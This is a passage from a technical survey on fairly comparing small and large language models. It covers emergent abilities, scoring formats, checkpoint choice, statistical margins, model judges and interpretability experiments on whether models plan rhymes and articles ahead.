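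The Decoder notes that a developer could also make the rare task more common in the training data. This would be cheaper than training a larger model, but it is easier to do for arithmetic than for unstated meaning, because the developer has to know which pattern to add.

### The order of the training data

Some of the advantage of size may come from the order in which developers train models on different data. For example, by the time mid-training adds more code and mathematics, the earlier data has already shaped the model. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested whether this order puts small models at a disadvantage.

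Their clearest results come from simple image classifiers. They trained some of these networks first on pictures with random labels and then on the correct ones. Small networks never fully recovered from the random labels, although networks of the same size did well when trained only on correct labels. Large networks ended up nearly as accurate either way. The small networks had to reuse many of the units they had used to fit the random labels, while the large ones could use others.

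The evidence from language models is weaker. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on either English or one of four alternatives (code, mathematics, German or Finnish) for the first half of training, then on mostly English for the second half. At all three sizes, the models that started with an alternative finished with a higher loss on English than those that started with English. However, the models that started with English had also trained on more English in total. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half was long enough for learning to level off. They gave larger models more data, so this test does not show that the penalty shrinks with size.

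They then replaced 30% of the training steps with samples of the English text that would otherwise come later. At 1 billion parameters, this lowered both the final English loss and the loss on all the data combined, and the English loss fell whatever kind of data came in the first half of training. A better training order might therefore let a small model learn something it would otherwise miss.

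### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In the worked example, one extra place takes the rare task from completely unlearned to two-thirds learned. Researchers have reported similar jumps in real models since GPT-3 but have disagreed about whether they are genuine.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the standard definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. GPT-3 models could barely add and subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at 175 billion parameters, but Google's PaLM did better than chance at 540 billion.

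Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower these sizes, and did not claim that any of them was a fixed requirement. This soon happened on MMLU, one of the tests on their list, when LLaMA-13B outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Wei and colleagues also found that on six tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that scored close to chance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the sudden jumps in performance seen as models grow. They found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

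Exact matching produces a jump for the reason Janus gave with the example of 100 tokens, since one wrong token spoils the whole answer. The same is true of any task whose steps must all succeed, and even ten steps are enough:

| Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 90% to 99%, success over ten steps rises from 35% to 90%. Two models with these accuracies would both get at least 90% of individual inferences right, but a reader who gave them a story that takes ten small inferences to follow might conclude that only one of them understands stories.

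Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, using multiplication and addition problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of completely correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test questions, because 100 questions are too few to detect a success rate of 0.1%, and found that the small models could solve a few of the problems.

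The calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, that steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, checked what happens in practice. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more steps, a benefit of size that a one-step test would not show.

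Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. At a constant 99% per step, a model would have an even chance of completing 69 steps, but the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, dropped below 50% within 15 steps. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of previous answers, later answers got worse, and larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. The experiment used instruction-following chat models, so base models may differ.

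Partial-credit scores can be misleading too. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a task in which models unscramble words. The usual partial-credit score for this task counts how many tokens need changing. It hardly distinguished hard questions from easy ones and was a poor guide to how often the models got the whole word right. A smooth curve on such a measure therefore does not prove that a model is getting steadily closer to solving the task.

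### Loss as a better guide than size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model's performance depends on its loss, however the model reached it. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on more text did as well as a larger one trained on less, provided their losses were equal.

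On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were examinations and arithmetic word problems in each language, models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the two examination benchmarks using a continuous score, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and still found a threshold. So scoring rules do not explain every jump. The threshold does not correspond to a fixed model size either, because a small model can cross it with enough training.

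This finding holds only for models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later work confirming that models with equal loss have equal abilities even when their designs differ, as long as the training data is the same. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), loss can fail to predict ability at all when the test material is unlike the training text. Scores on individual benchmarks are also harder to predict than loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites an estimate that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and notes that better scoring helps with only some of the rest.

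The OLMo experiments suggest a further exception. When the injected comparison task was rare enough, larger models did better on it than smaller models with the same loss on ordinary text. This is compatible with Du and colleagues' finding, because their benchmarks probably draw on common patterns, and a rare pattern barely affects the average loss. If subtle understanding depends on rare patterns, a small and a large model with the same loss could still differ in it.

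### Jumps that depend on data and on chance

Newer experiments have found jumps that persist under smooth scoring, and help explain what causes them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, while slightly larger ones learned most of them. This critical size was lower when biographies made up more of the mixture. The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the cause.

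Gu and colleagues explain the jump much as Huang's team would. They compare a model to someone packing a bag of limited size, who takes the most valuable items first. As the model's capacity grows, the best use of the next bit of space suddenly switches from web text to biographies. Longer training made little difference. With biographies making up 20% of the training mixture, a model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each one about 3,000 times. The researchers saw similar jumps when they inserted exercises in calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to facts.

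Chance also affects what a model learns. A model starts training with random parameters, determined by a number called the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add long numbers, and tested them on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model per size might see a sudden jump or a steady climb, depending on the seeds.

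Zhao and colleagues found the same split on MMLU. Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so they randomized the top layer of existing Qwen2.5 base models and trained them further, repeating this 80 times for each model. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the new training data, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at least 25%. When the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, the smaller models still formed two groups.

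In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability appears. They used the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one test, the models had to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds.

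In each case, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. At the same time, some of the model's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, began attending to the right tokens. To test whether this caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoint from just before the jump and made 16 of its heads attend to the same tokens as in the later checkpoint. That recovered most of the improvement. The same thing happened on a task closer to ordinary reading, identifying which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

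Because of this randomness, comparing one small model with one large model can mislead. Suppose that 30% of small models and 90% of large ones would learn a certain pattern, depending on the seed. A tester with one of each would find the pattern only in the large model 63% of the time, in both models 27% of the time, and only in the small one 3% of the time. A tester who found it only in the large model might conclude that small models cannot learn the pattern, although 30% of them do. Testing several models of each size would help, but this is practical only for small models, since developers seldom train more than one very large model.

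## Preparing a fair comparison

Two models trained in the same way can differ by chance, and most of the pairs people compare also differ in many ways besides size. A tester has to choose the models, a checkpoint of each, the prompts and a scoring method. Any of these choices can create or hide a gap of ten points or more between two models.

### Choosing the models

The cleanest comparison uses a size ladder, a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes with the same method and data. The Pythia models are an example.

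Between families, differences in data, training method and date can matter as much as size. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, proposed a standard procedure for testing base models and applied it to 15 of them on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of the average scores were:

| Base model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 49.0 |
| Pythia-6.7B | 59.1 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 65.1 |
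| OLMo-7B | 65.3 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 (a later version) | 75.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 78.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 88.4 |

Within the Pythia family, a model with nearly seven times as many parameters scored 10 points higher. Two versions of OLMo-7B, with the same number of parameters, also differ by 10 points. Someone who compared only Pythia-6.7B with StableLM2-1.6B might conclude that smaller models are better.

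Models in the same family can differ in more than size. Sirovatka and colleagues trained the two smaller Trinity models on one mixture of data and the largest on another, with newer selection methods and more languages. Comparing the 6- and 26-billion-parameter models is therefore fairer than comparing either with the 400-billion-parameter one, though the smaller has 56 layers and the larger only 32. Three or more sizes are better than two, since one lucky training run is less likely to produce a steady trend across all of them.

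A comparison across families is still useful for finding out which of two available models does a task better, but it doesn't explain why.

### Choosing the checkpoints

Arcee's largest model shows how much scores can depend on the checkpoint. Its two base checkpoints have the same design and number of parameters, but TrueBase was trained on 10 trillion tokens and Base on the full 17 trillion. The table takes TrueBase's scores from its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, and Base's scores from Sirovatka and colleagues.

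| Benchmark | TrueBase | Base |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 48.2 | 65.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 51.6 | 66.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 81.0 | 88.6 |
| MMLU | 78.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 88.1 | 90.1 |
| WinoGrande (who or what a word refers to) | 81.5 | 80.8 |

Base gained 17 points over TrueBase in mathematics and 14 on MMLU-Pro, but scores on the two tests closest to ordinary reading barely changed. Comparing TrueBase with another company's finished base model would therefore make the large model look weak at mathematics for reasons unrelated to its size.

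Base had both 7 trillion more training tokens and the final phase of falling learning rate (often called annealing), so the table can't show how much each contributed. *Covenant-72B* (2026) gives scores for a 72-billion-parameter model immediately before and after annealing, which used about 1% of its training tokens. The model's MMLU score rose from 62.5 to 67.1, while its HellaSwag score fell from 81.4 to 80.6. Annealing may also change how a model writes. *PLLuM* (2025) reports that a family of Polish base models wrote more coherent and relevant text after annealing, though this finding is based on an informal reading of samples.

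According to Arcee AI, most base models have some instruction data in their training. TrueBase has none, but the data for Trinity Large includes about 6.5 trillion tokens of web pages that other models rewrote, some as questions and answers. TrueBase probably trained on part of this data, which could make it better at question formats than an older base model.

Singh (2026), who leads pretraining at Arcee, argues in *The Base Model is Dead* that base models that reflect the human internet are disappearing. By his figures, web text made up about 85% of GPT-3's training data but only 15% of the data for MAI-Thinking-1, a recent Microsoft model. Code, science and mathematics have replaced much of it. NVIDIA even trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on chat-style questions and answers during pretraining, which developers used to save for post-training. Singh attributes the change to reinforcement learning,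 which now plays a much larger part in building a model, so developers choose pretraining data to prepare for it.

Singh adds "but not really" to his title because these models still learn by predicting the next token. He gives few examples, and he favors synthetic data himself. But Microsoft avoided synthetic data and still cut the share of web text, so the trend away from web text doesn't depend on that preference. The trend complicates any comparison between an old, very large base model and a new, small one. If the old model follows a story better, that may be because more of its training text was ordinary prose.

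The best remedy is to compare checkpoints from the same stage of training, and to state how many tokens each was trained on, whether its learning rate had fallen and whether its data included instructions. The length of the test material also matters, because TrueBase accepts at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words of English. A test that uses long stories would have to exclude TrueBase or shorten the stories.

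### Writing the prompts

A tester can give a base model an unfinished sentence to complete instead of a question. For example, to test whether the model understands why a character left a letter unopened, the prompt can end with "Anna left the letter unopened because". Careless prompts may hurt some models more than others, since Janus found that GPT-4 base went wrong when a prompt contained contradictions that an older model worked into its story.

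The OLMES procedure uses the same five hand-picked, solved examples in its few-shot prompts for every model. Their answers are balanced because a prompt in which four of five answers are "A" may lead a model to favor "A".

Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because the prompt may suit some models better than others. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, using one prompt for each type of problem. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction raised the large models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the small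 models' from 84.4% to about 81%. Hakim concludes that the large models had been introducing errors by writing too much.

The experiment supports that explanation only weakly. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them. Almost any change to the prompt would alter some answers, and since most of the original answers were poor, most alterations would be improvements. Testing a harmless rewording alongside the brief prompt would have shown how much of the gain came from this selection effect.

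The brief prompt also changed the format of the answers. On multiple-choice questions, the scoring program marked any answer without a letter as wrong, but only the brief prompt asked for a letter. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, where both prompts specified the form of the answer, the small models' lead did not shrink (23.5 points before, 24.3 after). In arithmetic, the large models went from 13 points behind to 8 ahead, which missing letters can't explain, but this result comes from at most 13 problems.

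Most of Hakim's 31 models were post-trained, and only five have "Base" in their names. Hakim suspects that the wordiness comes from post-training, in which human raters reward thorough answers, so base models may not have this problem. They also don't reliably follow instructions to be brief, so short solved examples are a better way to get short answers from them.

A tester can guard against an unlucky prompt by trying several on each model and reporting the range of scores. If the tester reports only the score from each model's best prompt, they should choose that prompt using separate practice questions, because choosing it on the test itself would inflate the score.

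### Scoring multiple-choice answers

Base models provide stronger evidence that one fixed format can understate a large model's ability. A tester can score a multiple-choice question in two ways. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options and the model must predict "A", "B", "C" or "D". In the full-answer format, or cloze, the prompt contains only the question. The tester measures the probability the model gives to each answer's text and counts the most probable one as the model's answer.

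Predicting the letter of an answer is an unusual task for a model trained on ordinary documents, and weak base models can't do it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the weakest eight of the 15 models that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues tested scored near chance with letters but better than chance with full answers. Llama3-70B did better with letters, scoring 93.7% compared with 69.0% on full answers. Using only one format for every model would therefore understate the ability of either the large model or the small ones.

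Models learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter during training. OLMo-7B-0424's letter scores on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens. Its full-answer scores had been rising well before that, so it could already identify some of the correct answers.

The better format also depends on the task. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models both ways without solved examples. Their average accuracies include:

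| Benchmark | Letter | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Questions that ask "which of the following" often make little sense unless the model sees the options. When the task is to continue a passage, as in HellaSwag, scoring the full text of each answer is closer to what the model learned to do. Tests of unstated meaning that ask for the next line of a story therefore probably suit the full-answer format, whatever the model's size. Showing the model up to ten solved examples narrowed the gaps between the two formats but did not always close them.

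Longer full answers tend to be less probable. An answer of two tokens with a probability of 30% each has a total probability of 9%. An answer of five tokens with a probability of 50% each has a total probability of about 3%, although each token was easier to predict. Testers correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length. Another correction compares the answer's probability with and without the question, which helps when the right answer contains unusual words.

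The OLMES procedure scores every model in both formats and keeps the better result, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same rule. This avoids marking a small model down because it can't answer with letters, but it can exaggerate the gap between a model that has just learned the format and one that hasn't. For example, the older version of OLMo-7B did better with full answers on all ten benchmarks, while the newer version did better with letters on six. The newer version gained an average of 14 points on those six and only 4 on the others. Some of its 10-point lead may therefore come from learning the letter format, so a careful tester would publish both scores.

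### Generated answers and bits per byte

In mathematics and programming tests, the model usually writes an answer and a program checks it. This all-or-nothing scoring can hide partial skill in a small model. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a separate, easier set of tests for decisions made with little computing, such as those based on models with under 1 billion parameters.

A tester can get more information from a weak model by measuring how well it predicts a correct answer or any other chosen text. Loss per token won't do if the models have different vocabularies. Bits per byte divides the total penalty by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

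bits per byte = (number of tokens × loss per token) ÷ (0.693 × number of bytes)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. It converts nats, the unit of penalties based on natural logarithms, into bits. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 bytes of text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Total penalty | 500 nats | 480 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

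Model B has the higher loss per token but predicts the text better, because it has fewer tokens to predict.

Bits per byte is fairer than loss per token, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that it still depends on the vocabulary. For example, two untrained models that consider every token equally likely can get very different scores. One reads single bytes, with 256 possibilities, so it scores 8 bits per byte. The other uses Arcee's vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Its loss is 17.6 bits per token, but a token covers 4.84 bytes of English on average, so it scores 3.6 bits per byte and looks much better, even though neither model has learned anything.

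The problem persists after training. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 models that other researchers had trained on the same documents with different vocabularies. Bits per byte on a benchmark's text was only weakly related to the score on that benchmark, with correlations between +0.02 and −0.30 on four tests. One reason is that bits per byte measures how well a model predicts the answer's exact wording, while a multiple-choice score depends only on whether the model ranks the right answer above the wrong ones.

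*Signal and Noise* (2025) is more favorable to bits per byte. It measures how well ordinary scores and bits per byte on the correct answer each separate real differences between models from random variation. Switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio on GSM8K from 1.2 to 7.0. For 90% of the benchmarks, it also made results at 150 million parameters a better predictor of which model would perform better at 1 billion. The two findings are consistent if the models in *Signal and Noise* shared a vocabulary, as models in one development series usually do. If so, bits per byte is well suited to comparing sizes within a series, especially small ones, but a narrow lead between model families means little.

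### How many questions a test needs

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different result. For questions scored right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* the number of questions. A model that gets 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If a second model has about the same error, the standard error of the difference between them is 3.2 × √2, or 4.6 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 9 points either way. A score of 70% against 76% would therefore not show which model is better. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,800 questions.

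If both models answer the same questions, the tester can measure the difference between them more precisely by comparing their scores on each question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, and this paired comparison removes the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the margin on 200 questions falls from 9 points to 6.4. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that paired comparisons can sometimes detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. They can detect even smaller differences when the tester averages several answers to each question or uses the models' probabilities directly, because both methods remove some of the randomness from the scores.

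Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten such questions provide less evidence than ten about separate passages. On DROP, a reading test with 588 passages and 9,622 questions, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error. To test subtle understanding, 200 short stories with one question each provide more evidence than 20 stories with ten questions each.

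Questions that nearly all models get right, or nearly all get wrong, add almost nothing to a comparison. For 17% of the problems in Hakim's experiment, at least nine in ten models got the answer right, and for another 10%, at least nine in ten got it wrong. Comparing many models also means that some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for these calculations, reanalyzes a public ranking with a correction for this and finds that a third of the gaps between neighboring models are not significant.

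None of these margins covers the chance differences between training runs, however many questions the test has.

### Reading free text blind

Some qualities that users attribute to very large models, such as nuance, appear only in longer passages. To test for them, readers can compare two continuations of the same prompt without knowing which model wrote which. The tester should fix the length and sampling settings in advance, randomize the order, and use the first continuation from each model instead of picking a good one.

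Detecting a small preference takes many comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons a tester needs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true preference from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True preference for one model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 57% | about 400 |
| 63% | about 115 |
| 80% | about 20 |

OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on about 57% of queries in each of two categories, so an independent check of either result would need about 400 comparisons. The comparisons should use many different prompts, because 400 votes on five prompts would mostly measure which model people prefer on those five.

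Reading 400 pairs of stories is slow, so many researchers ask another language model to judge, but this is unreliable for literary quality. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), a model and human reviewers judged the same 30 pairs blind. They agreed on which text followed its instructions better in 63% of pairs, but on which was better written in only 40%. Agreement on writing quality scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The sample is small, and only one person read each pair, so differences in taste may explain some of the disagreement. Random error by the model explains less of it, because the model chose the same text in 83% of pairs when the researchers reversed the order.

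Larger problems appear when the judge is biased. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model judge systematically favored stories written by AI over stories written by people, even though it was not told who wrote them. Human readers did not. In a test of marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that model judges usually ranked the models quite differently from human panels, with rank correlations of at most about 0.35. Replacing one judge with another often changed the ranking. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) gave four judges the same blind instructions and found that they differed most in how often they named a winner at all.

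A judge that favors the style of recent AI text could give a new small model an advantage over an old large one, regardless of how well either understood the story. Model judges are safer for narrow questions, such as whether a continuation contradicts the story, but only after the tester has checked a sample of their answers against those of human readers. Human readers are still the better choice for judging whether a continuation reflects an unstated meaning.

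## Testing whether a model plans ahead

If the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", a language model could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme, then search for a last word that rhymes and makes sense. Or it could choose "rabbit" before starting the line and write the earlier words to lead up to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so a neat rhyme doesn't prove that the model planned ahead, and neither does a fitting end to a story.

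To tell the two methods apart, researchers examine the model's activations, which are lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token and use when processing later tokens. If the model selected "rabbit" in advance, its activations should represent the word before it appears.

### Finding a future word in the activations

The simplest method is probing. Researchers record the activations at one point in many texts, note which word the model later wrote in each, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict that word from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the later word, but not that the model uses it.

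*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen also repeated an experiment that earlier researchers had presented as evidence of planning. Models read the first sentence of a children's story and added a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe could often predict from the activations at the end of the prompt which of four common animals would appear.

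Hanna and Ameisen then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal, and most kept the original one. The wording also showed little preparation for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote of "a small, curious fox", but both adjectives could also describe a squirrel.

They therefore require both forward and backward planning before they say that a model plans. In forward planning, the model has an internal representation of a later word or idea, and this representation causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead naturally to the planned one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas" and use that to write the word later. That would be forward planning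 only, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

### Changing the activations

To show that a model's activations cause what it writes later, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model then writes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts and copy activations from one run into the other, at a chosen token and layer. If one prompt's first line ends in "fright" and the other's ends in "fear", they can copy activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and check whether the model's next line rhymes with "fear".

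Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction instead. For example, researchers can average the activations for many lines that end in words like "pain", subtract the average for lines that end in words like "sick", and add the difference to the activations while the model reads a new line. They can also strengthen or weaken a single feature, which is a pattern in the activations that usually corresponds to one recognizable thing, such as rabbits or the end of a line of verse. Researchers find features with a transcoder, a separate program trained to imitate part of the model in a form people can interpret.

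Patching uses activations that the model itself produced, but it copies everything at that position, including information unrelated to the plan. Steering can be more selective, but a strong push may put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. The experiment can then show that the model can follow a plan without showing that it normally makes one. Failures are hard to interpret with either method, because the model may store the plan at another token or spread it over several. If only the last word changes, the experiment provides no evidence of backward planning.

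### The rabbit couplet

The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

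When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it could end with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same change at other tokens had no effect. The words leading up to the ending also changed, because the "rabbit" features had been activating features for comparisons, which helped produce "like". The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

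Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the team set out to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not plan its rhymes, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the evidence of planning. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed the rest, or the model may not always plan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a post-trained assistant of undisclosed size, so the study provides little evidence about base models or the effect of size.

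### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether size affects planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their tasks requires planning only one word ahead. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" because of a word it hasn't written yet.

The task had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a". A model that always chose "a" would therefore score 77% overall, so the researchers scored the two articles separately. All five models were right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "a". When the answer was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models did progressively better, and the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

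In a second task, the models had to continue sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose "is", while the smaller ones mostly wrote "are", producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The small models could do the arithmetic, since they gave the right number even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, but they had not learned to use that number to choose the verb before it.

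The researchers then tested whether features for the coming noun caused the choice of article. Switching off the "accountant" features made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying the features' activation by five made "an" much more likely on sentences where a model had failed. Random features did not have this effect. Neither change made much difference when the right article was "a", which the models choose by default.

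Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" makes "an" more likely simply because the two words often occur together. They froze all the other features, leaving only that direct route, and the effects became much weaker. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had planning features too, but far fewer were active when the models failed than when they succeeded.

Most of these tests used post-trained models, but an appendix compares them with their base versions. At 1.7 billion parameters and above, the base models chose "an" correctly more often than the post-trained ones. The post-trained models did much better at choosing between "is" and "are", and no base model chose "is" reliably, even at 14 billion parameters. The base models could work out the number, so they too failed by not using it early enough to choose the verb.

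Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, whereas arithmetic is a focus of post-training. Using only one of these tasks could therefore mislead a tester about whether base models plan less well than assistants. A model that plans in one task also may not plan in another. In a Spanish version of the article task, with "el" and "la", no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and the models had few planning features.

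The researchers think that models learn each kind of planning separately, starting with the kinds that reduce the loss most, which fits the competition between common and rare tasks described earlier. They also mention a reason pretraining may do little to encourage planning, which is that the model always reads the true text. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", its loss is higher on that token, but it then sees the correct "an" and can continue as if it had made no mistake. When a model trains on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, the "a" stays in the text and the model has to continue from it.

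### Planning a rhyme

Writing a rhyme requires planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. It seems to have worked out the rhyme mostly near the end of the second line. There, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the sound.

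Steering showed some forward planning. At the end of the first line, the researchers turned down the features for the original rhyme and turned up those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme often changed too, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the model toward the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme about as often after the original words as after the changed ones.

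Some couplets in the larger models were exceptions, in which a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active early enough to produce the whole phrase "in the night". The researchers also steered with such features in ordinary children's stories. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of the results contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

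In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used both base and post-trained versions, except for Qwen3-32B, which has no public base version. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they used 85 lines to calculate the steering directions and another 20 for testing, generating 50 possible second lines from each.

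Steering on the last word of the first line made the models produce the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed without steering. The rate was much lower only in the models that rhymed worst, such as the base version of Gemma3 1B. Larger models generally rhymed better than smaller ones, and post-trained models better than base models.

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning with a method they call regeneration. After a first line that ended in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They then removed the first line and the word "trick", and had the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". If it often chose a word that rhymes with "brick", the remaining words must have made such a rhyme more likely. All 23 models chose a rhyming word more often than chance.

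A shared topic could produce the same result without planning. A first line about a bird's wing is likely to lead to a second line about birds, and then to "sing". Steering helps rule this out because it changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same. For example, after a line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a different sound, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Across the models, lines written under steering led to the new rhyme nearly as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

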